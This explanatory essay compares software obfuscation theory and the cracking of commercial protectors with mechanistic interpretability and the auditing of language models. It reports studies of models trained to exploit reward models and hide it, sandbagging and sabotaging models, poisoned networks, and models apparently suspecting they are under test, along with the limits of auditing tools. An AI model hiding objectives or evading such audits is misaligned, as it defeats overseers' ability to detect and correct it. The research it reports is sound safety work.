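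An attacker who has the obfuscated programs can give C to D as its input. C still returns 7306 for 4821 no matter how scrambled it is, so D returns 1. If the attacker has the dummy instead of C, D returns 0. Without reading the code of either program, the attacker learns whether they have C or the dummy, which inputs and outputs alone would not have revealed.

Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into one program with a switch that selects which of them runs. The attacker separates the two halves and runs D on C. If the programs' inputs have a fixed length, the obfuscated C may be too long for D to take as input, so Barak and colleagues build a more elaborate D from cryptographic functions.

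They also construct programs whose inputs and outputs reveal practically nothing about the source code, but whose entire source code an attacker can quickly recover from any working version. This is true even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or the obfuscated program occasionally gives a wrong result.

### What the theorem leaves open

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". Ordinary programs, such as a licence check, have no reason to examine their own code. The theorem rules out a protector that works perfectly on every program, but it may still be possible to hide many programs well. For example, a password check can store a hash of the password, and someone who reads all of the check's code may be no closer to knowing it.

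Limiting a protector to simple programs doesn't avoid the problem. Under widely believed assumptions, even a very restricted class of circuits contains counterexamples. A class simple enough to exclude them would also exclude many useful cryptographic programs.

Even ideal obfuscation wouldn't have stopped the hypervisor bypasses of 2026, because an ideally obfuscated game responds to every input just as the original does. Vitalik Buterin (2026) points out in *Obfuscation* that obfuscating a program also can't prevent people from copying it.

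### Hiding which version the programmer wrote

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, define it for circuits, which are programs built from logic gates with a fixed number of inputs and no loops. An efficient randomized algorithm iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets two conditions:

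- For every circuit C and every input x, the obfuscated circuit iO(C) gives the same output as C.
- For any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient attacker A can tell the obfuscated versions apart: |Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε.

For example, C₀ might calculate x + y directly, while C₁ uses the disguised form from earlier, (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y). Someone adds idle gates to the smaller circuit to make the sizes equal, tosses a coin to choose one of the two, obfuscates it and gives the result to an attacker. Even an attacker who knows both originals can do almost no better than guess which one was chosen.

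This doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a very slow method that goes through all circuits of the original's size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. The method outputs the same circuit for C₀ and C₁, so nobody can tell which one went in, but that circuit may still be readable.

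Still, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) would hide at least as much as VMProtect does. Suppose V is the VMProtect version of a program P, and P is padded with idle code to match V in size. If an attacker could extract a secret from iO(P), the same attack would work on iO(V), since otherwise the attack could be used to tell the two apart. But anyone who has V can run the obfuscator on it, so they could already have extracted the secret from V. The same reasoning applies to any other protector. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Goldwasser and Rothblum with the general result that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is the best possible kind of obfuscation.

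### Four assumptions and their condition in December 2026

Before 2020, every known construction depended on new assumptions made up for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. Jain and colleagues proved that four assumptions with a long history are enough:

| Assumption | What an attacker is assumed unable to do |
|---|---|
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Tell the results of linear equations from random numbers when the results contain small errors |
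| Learning parity with noise (LPN) | Do the same when only a few results are wrong, but by any amount |
| Simple pseudorandom generator | Tell its output from random bits, although each bit depends on only a fixed number of bits of a shorter random seed |
| SXDH | Tell a certain combination of two hidden numbers from a random value, in two mathematical groups linked by an operation called a pairing |

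An example with the secret numbers 3 and 5, in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 16, shows how errors hide a secret. The sum 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 is 26, which becomes 9, and adding an error of 1 makes the published result 10. Two suitable equations without errors would reveal both secrets, but no known method can solve equations with errors and hundreds of secret numbers in a reasonable time.

The theorem assumes that all four problems are subexponentially hard. Roughly, this means that for some constant c above 0, an attacker who takes about 2 to the power nᶜ steps still has almost no chance of success, where n is the size of the problem.

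SXDH looks the weakest of the four, because a large quantum computer could break it. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main open question in the field is whether a quantum-safe version exists. All current candidates based on lattices, the geometric structures behind LWE, need additional non-standard assumptions, and cryptographers have broken many of these.

There may also be a more immediate problem. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption, after private warnings from AI companies. The agency told organizations to check their systems for several kinds of cryptography, including pairing-based cryptography. Garrett (2026) cautions in *What do we do with keys?* that an algorithm missing from the agency's recommended list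 isn't necessarily insecure.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Pairings use different elliptic curves, and nobody has published the attack, so outsiders can't tell whether it affects SXDH.

LWE is in better condition. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes encryption faster, but the theorem's version of LWE uses unstructured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports no better attack on unstructured lattices and says that other Anthropic findings strengthen their theoretical foundation.

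Even a widely trusted assumption can turn out to be false. In October, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results about the difficulty of computational problems depended on. The refutation has no practical effect so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

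### Why no commercial protector uses it

Indistinguishability obfuscation is much too slow. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Vitalik Buterin puts the running time of the schemes with the best security proofs at more than λ¹⁰, where λ measures how hard the scheme is to break and is usually 100 or 120. With λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰ steps, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion steps per second. The real running time is far longer, and Buterin says it would exceed the lifetime of the universe. Even VMProtect's far smaller slowdown is acceptable only for selected functions.

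A newer scheme called Diamond iO is much faster but depends on less tested assumptions. Buterin still considered it infeasible in July 2026. PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, planned to obfuscate a program with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of 2026, and called this the first practical obfuscation "beyond lookup-table scale". A licence check that reads a serial number and a licence key could easily need more than 64 bits of input.

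Another approach, local mixing, is closer to what commercial protectors do. It adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) explains that local mixing's security doesn't depend on a known hard problem. Its designers hope to make it trustworthy by repeatedly attacking and repairing it, as cryptographers did with hash functions, and to use AI to do decades of this work in a few years. Buterin calls this a "wild and risky bet", because earlier attempts to hide keys inside a cipher's code have failed.

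### No proven minimum cost

Nobody has proved a lower bound on the number of steps needed to break VMProtect, Themida or Denuvo. There isn't even a proof that depends on assumptions, like the one by Jain and colleagues. The evidence for these protectors' strength comes from attempts to break them. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort needed to break the version it was tried on. But a failed attack, such as Claude Opus 4.7's on Thales's protector, doesn't show that other attackers would fail.

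Widely used hash functions have no such proof either, but cryptographers have attacked their published designs for decades. Goldwasser argues that confidence in cryptography should come from this kind of scrutiny. Protector vendors keep their designs secret and change them often, and crackers seldom announce their failures, so the same confidence in protectors isn't justified.

It is also hard to know how much a protector's stronger settings help. Making a cipher's key one bit longer doubles the work of trying every key. No protector vendor can offer a similar guarantee for a setting, because an attacker's tool may delete twice as much junk code almost as easily.

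The theorem by Barak and colleagues doesn't provide an attack on any commercial product or predict how long one would take, so a publisher who wants to know whether the next version of Denuvo will last a month has to look at how long earlier versions lasted and who is attacking it now.

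## What has it cost to find out what trained weights compute?

In 2025, tracing how a language model answered one short prompt took a few hours of human work and gave a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried. Nobody has explained a whole language model, so nobody knows how much work that would take. Auditors have needed only hours or days to find faults planted in a model, but they mostly studied its training data or what it wrote, without working out what the weights compute.

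### Numbers that nobody chose

A neural network multiplies its input by its weights and adds up the results, many times over. Before training, the weights are random. Training runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves each weight a little in that direction and repeats this with the next example.

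Suppose we train a network with a single weight, w, which starts at 1 and multiplies the input. For the input 2, the right answer is 6 but the network outputs 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w makes the error smaller. If each step moves w by a twentieth of the slope, the first step raises w to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step raises w to 2.28, and later steps bring it close to 3.

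In a very simple model, anyone can see what a weight of 3 does, even though no programmer chose it. But a large language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them all together. An analyst can look up any of them, but a weight of 0.37 between two numbered units has no name or comment to explain its purpose. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes models as learning their own strategies during training, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

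### Two concepts in one unit

A unit in a neural network combines many inputs into one number. Most units respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason is superposition, meaning the network represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts have to share units. This is why the obvious way to read a network, checking which texts activate each unit, usually fails.

Suppose one unit has to store both "tennis" and "tax". Training could give it the value 1 for texts about tennis and −1 for texts about tax. Two later units receive this value. One leaves it unchanged, the other reverses its sign, and both then replace negative results with 0.

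| Text | Stored value | Tennis reading | Tax reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tennis player's tax return | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, and that hardly matters if few texts mention both subjects. One unit has replaced two, but an analyst who looks at it alone finds that it responds to tennis and to tax. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that in real networks a concept is usually also spread across many units. The analyst therefore has to look for patterns across thousands of units.

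### Adding on a circle

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it, has had its clearest successes with tiny networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, which sum to 150, the answer is 37. The network has one layer and, going by its published dimensions, about 226,000 weights.

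The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized them, but needed around 10,000 passes through them to get the other pairs right too. By then it had developed a general method, which the researchers tried to identify.

The network turned out to add by going around a circle, as a clock does when nine o'clock plus five hours makes two o'clock. It converts each number into an angle and stores the angle's sine and cosine. From these it calculates the sine and cosine of the two angles added together:

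cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score, using another identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here w is 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of places the network moves around a circle of 113 for each unit. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single circle would leave some wrong answers almost level with the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five circles. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, and the wrong answer 45 score as follows:

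| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

(The real network gives some circles more weight than others.) At frequency 14 the two answers are nearly tied, but the other circles separate them.

This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on new pairs fell, so the other 5% probably contributes little of value. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a model that generates images, so the method isn't unique to one network.

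There seems to be no record of how many hours this analysis took. The network was also unusually easy to analyze, because it does only one thing and the researchers could test every possible input.

### One kind of sentence in GPT-2 small

A language model does many things, so researchers usually pick a single behavior to study. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million weights, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives a higher probability to the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary", than to the repeated name.

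The researchers looked for the circuit, the part of the network that produces this behavior. They concentrated on attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. The circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Some heads mark the name that occurs twice, others turn attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

To test this account, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value that carried no information about the names. The full model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. With the circuit alone, the difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

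The explanation is less complete than the 87% suggests. When the researchers disabled the main name-copying heads, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They added these backup heads to the circuit, then searched for combinations of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two scores differed by 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original score. The researchers also didn't explain the layers between the attention heads, which the model needs to do the task.

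The account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. The researchers concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

They mention leaving out some checks for lack of time but don't say how much time they spent. Their result covers only one kind of sentence, built from 15 templates, in a model that was already small by the standards of 2022.

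### Tracing a prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, applied this kind of analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. It explains one answer to one prompt, in six steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's ordinary units. The largest one has 30 million artificial units, called features. Training makes it imitate the original while keeping few features active at once, about 235 per token, so that each is more likely to stand for a single concept.
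2. Run the model on the prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the answer. This gives a graph that can have millions of connections.
4. Remove the parts that hardly affect the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and a five-hundredth of the connections.
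5. Name the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

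A large model can add very differently from the small network that went around circles. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out the last digit along another, then combines them into 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes the school method of carrying the 1. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's own explanation in place of examining its internal computation.

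Anthropic estimated that working out what a model computes on a prompt of only tens of words takes "a few hours of human effort". Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours, successful or not, one satisfying account takes about 12 hours on average. Modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic said it would have to improve the method to handle reasoning that long.

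Training the replacement also takes computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated this time for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, in hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. The dollar figures assume that renting an H100 costs $3 an hour.

| Model | Features | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 2 million | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 5 million | 3,844 | $11,500 |

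The larger model has 4.5 times as many weights but needs 18 times as much computing, partly because its replacement has more features and trains on more text. The researchers did not give a figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One replacement can be used for any number of prompts, and other people can use it too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for tracing popular models whose weights anyone can download.

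### What the tracing leaves out

Even a satisfying account covers only part of the computation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest replacement had an average error of 21.7% when imitating the original units, on a scale adjusted for their size. For a smaller research model, the error was 11.5%. When the small model's replacement had to run without corrections, it chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. (The test left out the easiest tokens, so it was harder than ordinary text.)

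Nobody can interpret the corrections that make the numbers match again. In one example, a user deliberately garbled the spelling of a request for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the garbled words was a correction, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, giving 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because attention had carried over information from option B, but not how the model had determined that 1945 was right. The researchers call their graphs essentially useless in such cases. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, explained attention heads but left out the layers in between.

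People also mislabel features. For addition, the researchers could check their labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that many were wrong. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as degrees of refusing a request.

### Agents that explain circuits

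AI agents might do some of this work. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small networks whose workings were already known. A compiler had turned short programs into the networks' weights, and further training then made the weights look more natural without changing which part does what.

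One network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. One of its parts marks every x, and another averages the marks. The agent has to work out what each part does, but not which parts matter. It inspects their activations (the numbers they produce for an input), proposes a role for each part, and writes code to test the proposal by changing those numbers. If the test fails, it proposes another.

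| Model behind the agent | Right role, of five | Quality of description, out of 1 | Right overall task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion weights | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always guessing the most common role would score 44%, so the first column overstates how well the agents did. The written descriptions are a harder test, and the best agents earned less than 60% of the available credit on them. The three stronger models usually started with a reasonable hypothesis, but they often planned a poor way to test it or wrote code that failed.

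These networks have only about two relevant parts on average. Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The circuit adds three numbers and has 10 parts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of them correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly.

Published circuits have the same weakness as published hacking puzzles, since the solution may be in a model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 could describe the circuit Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small from the question alone, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. The small networks avoid this problem, so they are a more convincing test, even though they are far simpler than any model in use.

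Khan and colleagues concentrated on accuracy rather than price. No one seems to have published a comparison of what an agent and a human researcher would charge to explain the same circuit.

### Can auditors find a planted objective?

The closest match to a timed cracking contest is a game that Marks and colleagues (2025) described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the errors of reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and asking users for tips, because it had learned that reward models score them highly. It tended not to disclose this when asked.

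Four teams who knew nothing about the model's objective had up to three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. The successful teams combined approaches such as searching the training data, prompting the model for revealing answers and looking for interpretable features.

This doesn't show that they could have found the objective from the weights alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that had succeeded in this game worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behavior back to the training data. The task would be harder for an auditor who lacks that data, or whose model has a fault that didn't come from any particular document.

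In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played the same game with access to conversations, training data and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Individual runs tended to stick to an early guess, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

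Three later tests used other models:

- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team of three or four people which of five models were hiding their abilities. The models derived from one with 70 billion weights.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, asked one researcher which of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. An agent had already put each model through some 2,100 test conversations.
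- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in 56 models and had an agent look for them. The agent could name ten suspicions per run, and one correct one was enough.

| Audit | Time or budget | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, no retraining | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models |
| Taylor and colleagues, retraining allowed | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 models |
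| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | About 2,100 conversations per model | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent and researcher | Two more hours | 5 of 5 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary conversation | 25,000 tokens per run | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 25,000 tokens per run | 58.0% of runs |

The team in the first test spent 240 hours, or 48 per model, and did worse than chance. An opposing team had built the models to mislead them, and some of the honest models had odd but harmless habits that caused false alarms. The sabotaging models in the second test did not conceal their behavior, and sometimes wrote that sabotage was their goal. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations, without analyzing any weights. So how well a model conceals its behavior seems to matter much more than how many hours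 an auditor spends.

*AuditBench* compared tools on the same models. The best tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but one of them lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The agents sometimes ignored useful tools, failed to pick out the relevant results or drew no conclusion from them. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, so a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

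### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic now says on its research page that it has techniques for understanding "models' inner workings in plain language". The most direct of these is the natural language autoencoder, which it published in May 2026. One copy of a language model describes a list of activations in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which favors descriptions that preserve as much of the information as possible.

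Anthropic tested the new tool on the model from the game by Marks and colleagues, without giving the auditing agent any training data. The agent found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs with the tool. Without it, the agent succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is better evidence of reading a model's internals than the earlier wins, but even with the new tool the agent failed in at least 85% of runs.

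Anthropic also used the method to audit the safety of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions suggested in 16% of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a common set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

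Those percentages depend on descriptions that can be wrong. Some mention phrases that don't occur in the conversation, such as "Wearing my white jacket". An auditor can catch such an error by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a statement about what the model suspected. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The claim about plain language fairly describes what the tool produces, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can read everything its models compute.

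The method needs no expert to interpret each graph, but it takes a lot of computation. It generates hundreds of tokens to describe each list of activations, and each layer of a model produces a separate list for every token. At 300 tokens per description, covering one layer for a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic considers the method impractical for whole transcripts or for monitoring a model throughout training, and did not give the cost of an audit in its announcement.

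## Does the fall of protectors show that trained weights can be read?

The fall of protectors is only weak evidence that people will be able to read trained weights. Crackers mostly change or recover small parts of programs that other people wrote, and they soon find out whether it worked. To show that a network has no harmful aim, an analyst would have to understand far more of it and would have no original to check the result against.

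### The hopeful argument

The case for optimism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts build protectors to defeat analysis.
2. Small groups with little money defeat these protectors anyway.
3. Nobody designed trained weights to resist analysis.
4. Weights should therefore yield to a comparable effort.

The argument's premises are mostly true. In a lawsuit, Denuvo accuses one anonymous person of defeating its protection in 26 games. But only attacks that recover code, such as devirtualization, are evidence about whether trained weights can be read, so the hypervisor bypasses don't count.

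The conclusion also rests on the assumption that something nobody tried to hide is easier to read than something experts tried to hide. Living cells are a counterexample, because nobody designed them to resist analysis, yet biologists are still far from explaining everything in them.

Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), likened weights to a compiled binary. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, matched the parts as follows:

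| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | A unit, or a pattern across several units |

On this view, the weights resemble bytecode, and the architecture is the interpreter that runs it. VMProtect's attackers have to work out an unfamiliar interpreter or remove it. Whoever trained a network already knows exactly how it multiplies and adds, but the weights are still hard to read. Success against protectors is therefore mostly success at working out or removing an interpreter, which isn't what makes networks hard to read.

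Olah hopes that weights can be read because, like a program's code, they are a finite description of what happens with an enormous number of inputs. Reverse engineers can read code instead of testing every input. But he expected reading weights to be "at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated computer program". In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he guessed that any interesting network is harder to understand than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, though he added that he knew little about reverse engineering ordinary software.

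### The argument that AI systems are grown

A protector wraps a program that people wrote. A licence check under VMProtect's invented instructions still contains an addition, a division and a comparison, so an analyst who removes the wrapping finds parts that every programmer knows. Training, by contrast, turns a goal directly into weights. Olah said in the same talk that "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

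Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize this difference. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. Lawfare quotes their description of today's systems as "grown, not crafted". For example, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI tries to escape during a test, nobody can search its code for the line that makes it do so.

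Their online supplement *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in it, whereas the supplement calls a language model an "inscrutable undocumented system built by an inhuman optimizer". It offers a guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, but doesn't explain where those figures come from.

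The supplement also describes a success. Researchers at the Transluce lab asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the most active parts of the network related to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but pointed out that the same fault would have been trivial to find in a five-line program.

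People can accept that AI systems are grown and still expect to read them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Olah. He would still "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. The disagreement is about whether training leaves something readable in the weights, even though nobody wrote it.

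### Is there an original to recover?

There is at least one general reason to expect trained weights to contain something readable. A participant in the debate *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* argues that a network with more weights than training examples can't just have memorized the examples if it also gets new ones right. Its method must therefore have a shorter description than the weights themselves.

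The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition fits this argument well, since it learned a general method from far fewer examples than it had weights. The trigonometric formulas for that method served much the same purpose as recovered source code, although nobody had written them into the network.

A shortened description of a model's weights can still be far too long to read. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and shortening one terabyte by a factor of a thousand would leave a gigabyte, about as much text as 2,000 novels. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) doubts that anyone could reduce the weights to a paragraph, but that is an unreasonable standard, since nobody can explain an operating system in a paragraph either.

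In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute studied networks with and without a human-style program behind them, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They had GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a network that plays the arcade game Breakout, without any training. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated such a network back into an ordinary program, which took GPT-6 Astra about four minutes and Claude Opus 5.5 about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

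Much less was recovered from trained networks. The researchers trained networks on three games they had designed, including a version of Whac-A-Mole, and gave GPT-6 Astra the weights. From the Whac-A-Mole weights, it identified the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it incorrectly described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand there and do nothing.

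Networks written by language models are easy to tell apart from trained ones. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote used only 4% of its weights, many of them large enough to work as on-off switches, while a trained one used nearly all of its weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) calls networks written by language models "programs in network form".

However, the tests weren't equally hard. The models that translated the Breakout network could analyze its weights with Python, and at first they also had the rules of the game. GPT-6 Astra had to read the trained networks without tools or rules. Nobody has shown that it would still miss the rule about the moles with the same help.

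Some trained networks may also do things that no one can write as a short program. The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote to recognize handwritten digits got 50% right on average, while a trained network of the same shape got 97%. GPT-6 Astra could not specify in advance what the trained network had learned, though an analyst might still be able to explain it afterwards.

An analyst can also guess what a human author would have built. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a hand-designed network that the trading firm published as a puzzle. The network output 0 for almost every input. A student named Alex reduced it from about 2 million parts to 75,000, but his computer still couldn't solve it. He then considered what a person would put in such a puzzle and guessed a hash function. He noticed that the network repeated a pattern 32 times and identified the function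 as MD5.

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda reports advice from Itay Yona, an expert in software reverse engineering, to think like the programmer who wrote the code. No programmer wrote a trained network's weights. An analyst can ask what training rewarded, but many different methods may earn the same reward.

### How can anyone tell that a reading is right?

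A cracked game runs or it doesn't, and a theorem prover can compare a devirtualized function with the original.

This kind of check exists for networks mainly when somebody has planted the answer. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the solvers had to find the hidden rule behind a small trained network's labels, and they got confirmation that their answer was right. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) worked on three language models with hidden behaviors. He first spent considerable effort looking for a secret string like those in hacking contests, but there was none. He instead had to find what triggered each behavior and watch the model change.

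An ordinary model doesn't come with a correct explanation to check proposed ones against. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering* questions whether people would reliably recognize a good explanation if they had one. AI Frontiers describes a case that supports this doubt, in which researchers thought they knew what one unit in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of text.

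Goworek and colleagues also found that a model can identify a poisoned network correctly but give the wrong explanation. They trained small language models to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then asked GPT-6 Astra to pick the poisoned model from a pair by reading the weights. When the poison had been part of training from the start, GPT-6 Astra was right in all 10 runs but never found the keyword. It pointed instead to rare tokens that were probably traces of the gibberish. When the researchers added the poison after training, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

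Researchers can test an explanation by intervening, as Transluce did with the dates and Bible verses. A successful test supports a claim about one behavior, but it can't show that the explanation is complete.

### How much must the analyst understand?

Each goal of a software attacker has a rough counterpart for networks:

| Attacker's goal | Question about a network | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
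| Bypass | Can some input make the unchanged network do what we want? | Trying inputs |
| Removal crack | Can we change one behavior? | Finding something that controls it |
| Devirtualize chosen functions | How does the network do one task? | Explaining the parts involved |
| Full account | Would the network pursue a harmful aim in any situation? | Knowing enough about the whole to rule out exceptions |

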